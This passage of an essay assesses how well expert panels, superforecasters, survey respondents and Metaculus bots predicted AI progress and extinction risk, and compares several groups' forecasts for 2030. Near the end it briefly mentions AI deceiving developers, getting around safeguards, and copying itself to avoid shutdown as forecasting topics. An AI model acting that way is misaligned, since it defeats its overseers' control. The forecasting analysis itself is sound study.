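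The LEAP panel's question fits the event better because it covered AI either solving a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially" assisting with one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts, who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, gave a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The proof came about fourteen months after the survey.

The experts' written reasons show how hard this was to foresee. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That problem, about the motion of fluids, turned out not to be the one that was solved. These experts were right that a solution was near, but their main evidence concerned the wrong problem and the wrong company. One expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay Institute's president,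 who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. Others argued that such problems need new concepts, which they thought language models couldn't produce.

The forecasts' scores may still depend on whether the organisers count the existing proof or wait for the prize to be awarded. Some panellists gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 partly because, they noted, at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award. If the organisers waited, the answer for 2027 would be "no" even though the proof already exists.

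One event can't show whether the panel was well calibrated, but it is better evidence about individual forecasters. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the proof favours someone who said 50% over someone who said 10% by 5 to 1. LEAP found that experts, superforecasters and the public had largely made the same forecast, so the proof can't show which group to trust.

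AI also kept improving at mathematics after the results that surprised the tournament's participants. *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's check of predictions for the year, reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 olympiad. A year earlier, the models had won gold but had all failed the last problem, usually the hardest.

### People who expected fast progress

Some forecasters did foresee rapid progress. In late 2024, the newsletter AI Digest began asking its readers and followers to predict how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the 421 respondents expected machines that outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from such machines above 10%. Only 38% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey had given a chance of 10% or more.

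| At the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
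| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were close on most of the tests, but even this unusually bullish group predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and that someone who expected it to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. The group also expected public concern to grow much more than it did.

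The forecasters had a mixed record on the dangers of AI. OpenAI rated the risks from its own models on a scale from low to critical, and the forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high, but it did. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They were wrong not to expect models to give real help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach "high".

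These results are not directly comparable with the tournament's. The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and looked up to three years ahead. AI Digest's respondents looked one year ahead and had already seen two years of rapid improvement in AI. Some of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

As in the tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show whose view of the future was better. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean, because one thinks the tests are a poor guide to real work.

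### Metaculus users, professionals and bots

Metaculus users' record on AI is weaker than the site's general reputation suggests. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Only 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023, since such a record builds up slowly and at first mostly covers the shorter questions. Prieto also mentions two earlier checks. One from July 2021 found weak signs that users had expected AI to progress faster than it did, and one from March 2023 found that they did worse on a set of AI questions than on the site's questions in general.

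Metaculus has since begun to test AI systems as forecasters. It gives a set of questions both to bots and to ten professional forecasters, hides the professionals' answers from the bots, and compares the median of the professionals with the median of the ten best bots. Metaculus gives Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical subject. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

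| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons was small enough to be due to chance, but they still did better as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't improve the forecasts. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, which fits the earlier finding that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

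Other comparisons also show that the gap between AI and human forecasters has narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports this finding from the institute's own test. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, when he checked the leaderboard. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

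Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that language models match superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, the company reports that the models haven't done so in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

The success of bots in Metaculus contests doesn't show that the 241 language models in Kauk's study, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, deserve as much trust as superforecasters. The best Metaculus bots search the news and often combine several models, while Kauk's models answered without web access. The contests also consist of questions that resolve within months, so even a bot that matches the best humans on them has not shown any skill at forecasting the year 2100, and neither have those humans.

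### Does faster progress mean more danger?

The superforecasters in the tournament were the most surprised by AI progress and also gave the lowest estimates of extinction. The two may be linked, because someone who gave AI a 2% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 might have imagined the AI of 2100 as too weak to threaten anyone. If so, they should now raise their estimate of extinction.

The forecasters' conditional estimates suggest how much their risk estimates depend on their expectations about AI progress. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 slightly more than fourfold. The LEAP experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In Carlsmith's chain, treating the first two steps as certain raises the superforecasters' total by a factor of only 1.4.

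A fourfold or fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' main estimate from 0.38% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, much closer to the AI experts' 3%. But the experts had underestimated progress too, and their median tripled when they assumed AGI. They would also have to raise their main estimate, so much of the disagreement would remain.

Defenders of the superforecasters' low estimates reply that how capable AI becomes and whether it causes a catastrophe are separate questions. The 2023 follow-up supports them. The sceptics and the concerned group both put the chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all important fields by 2100 at about 90%, yet their estimates of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. Similarly, AI researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome didn't change when their forecast date for human-level machines became much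 earlier.

On the tournament's resolved questions, high forecasts did best on AI tests and low forecasts did best on rare disasters, so a person who expected fast AI progress and no disasters would have an excellent record. But that record would be weaker evidence about long-term risk than it seems, because almost everyone expected a few years without disaster, including people who fear for humanity later in the century.

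A weakness of the reply is that it relies on conditional forecasts from the same people who were wrong about AI. A forecaster who misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics may also have misjudged how well it could deceive its developers or get around their safeguards. Her estimate of the danger *given* powerful AI would then need correcting too, and nothing in the record shows by how much. To take a small example, AI Digest's respondents predicted most of the test scores well but gave only a 30% chance to the rise in OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons. That rating, though, measured what a model could help someone do, not harm that had happened.

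Faster progress also leaves more time for something to go wrong before a fixed date such as 2100. If AGI arrives in 2040 rather than 2070, there are 60 years of possible danger instead of 30. At a small, constant yearly risk, the total risk would roughly double, even if nobody changed their mind about how dangerous AGI is. This matters especially for the superforecasters, many of whom seemed to think that AI could wipe out humanity but would need a long time to do it.

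The poor forecasts of AI progress are a good reason to distrust the very lowest estimates of extinction, particularly those that depended on AI staying weak, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular high estimate. Someone who already expected powerful AI and thought people would control it has little reason to change their mind because an AI won an olympiad medal.

### Questions that resolve by 2030

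The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, as do several from LEAP. Murphy and colleagues report the panel's forecasts for AI's share of work, electricity and investment. These are some of the main forecasts:

| By or in 2030 | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Superforecasters 1%, experts 9% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | Experts 75%, public 50% |
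| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | Experts 18%, public 10% |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | Experts 7%, superforecasters 6% |
| Global private investment in AI in a year | Experts $260 billion |
| International health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths | Superforecasters and experts, about 2 |

Other tournament questions cover spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, global temperature, solar and wind power, and the use of nuclear weapons. One of the AI researchers' forecasts can be tested sooner, because in 2023 they gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

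If the answer to the question about Bostrom is "yes", it could separate the tournament's groups more sharply than the other questions, favouring the experts by 9 to 1. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it very likely, as they did survival to 2100. The forecasts of work hours and FrontierMath scores should be more useful for comparing experts with the public, because any result will be closer to one group's number than to the other's.

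None of these outcomes is a takeover or a step that must come before one. The closest is a question in the 2023 follow-up about whether testers will find that the best models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether accuracy correlates with any particular view of extinction, using forecasts made five to eight years ahead. A link could appear over that longer period, though none did over the first three years, because forecasters had to look beyond the next few models.
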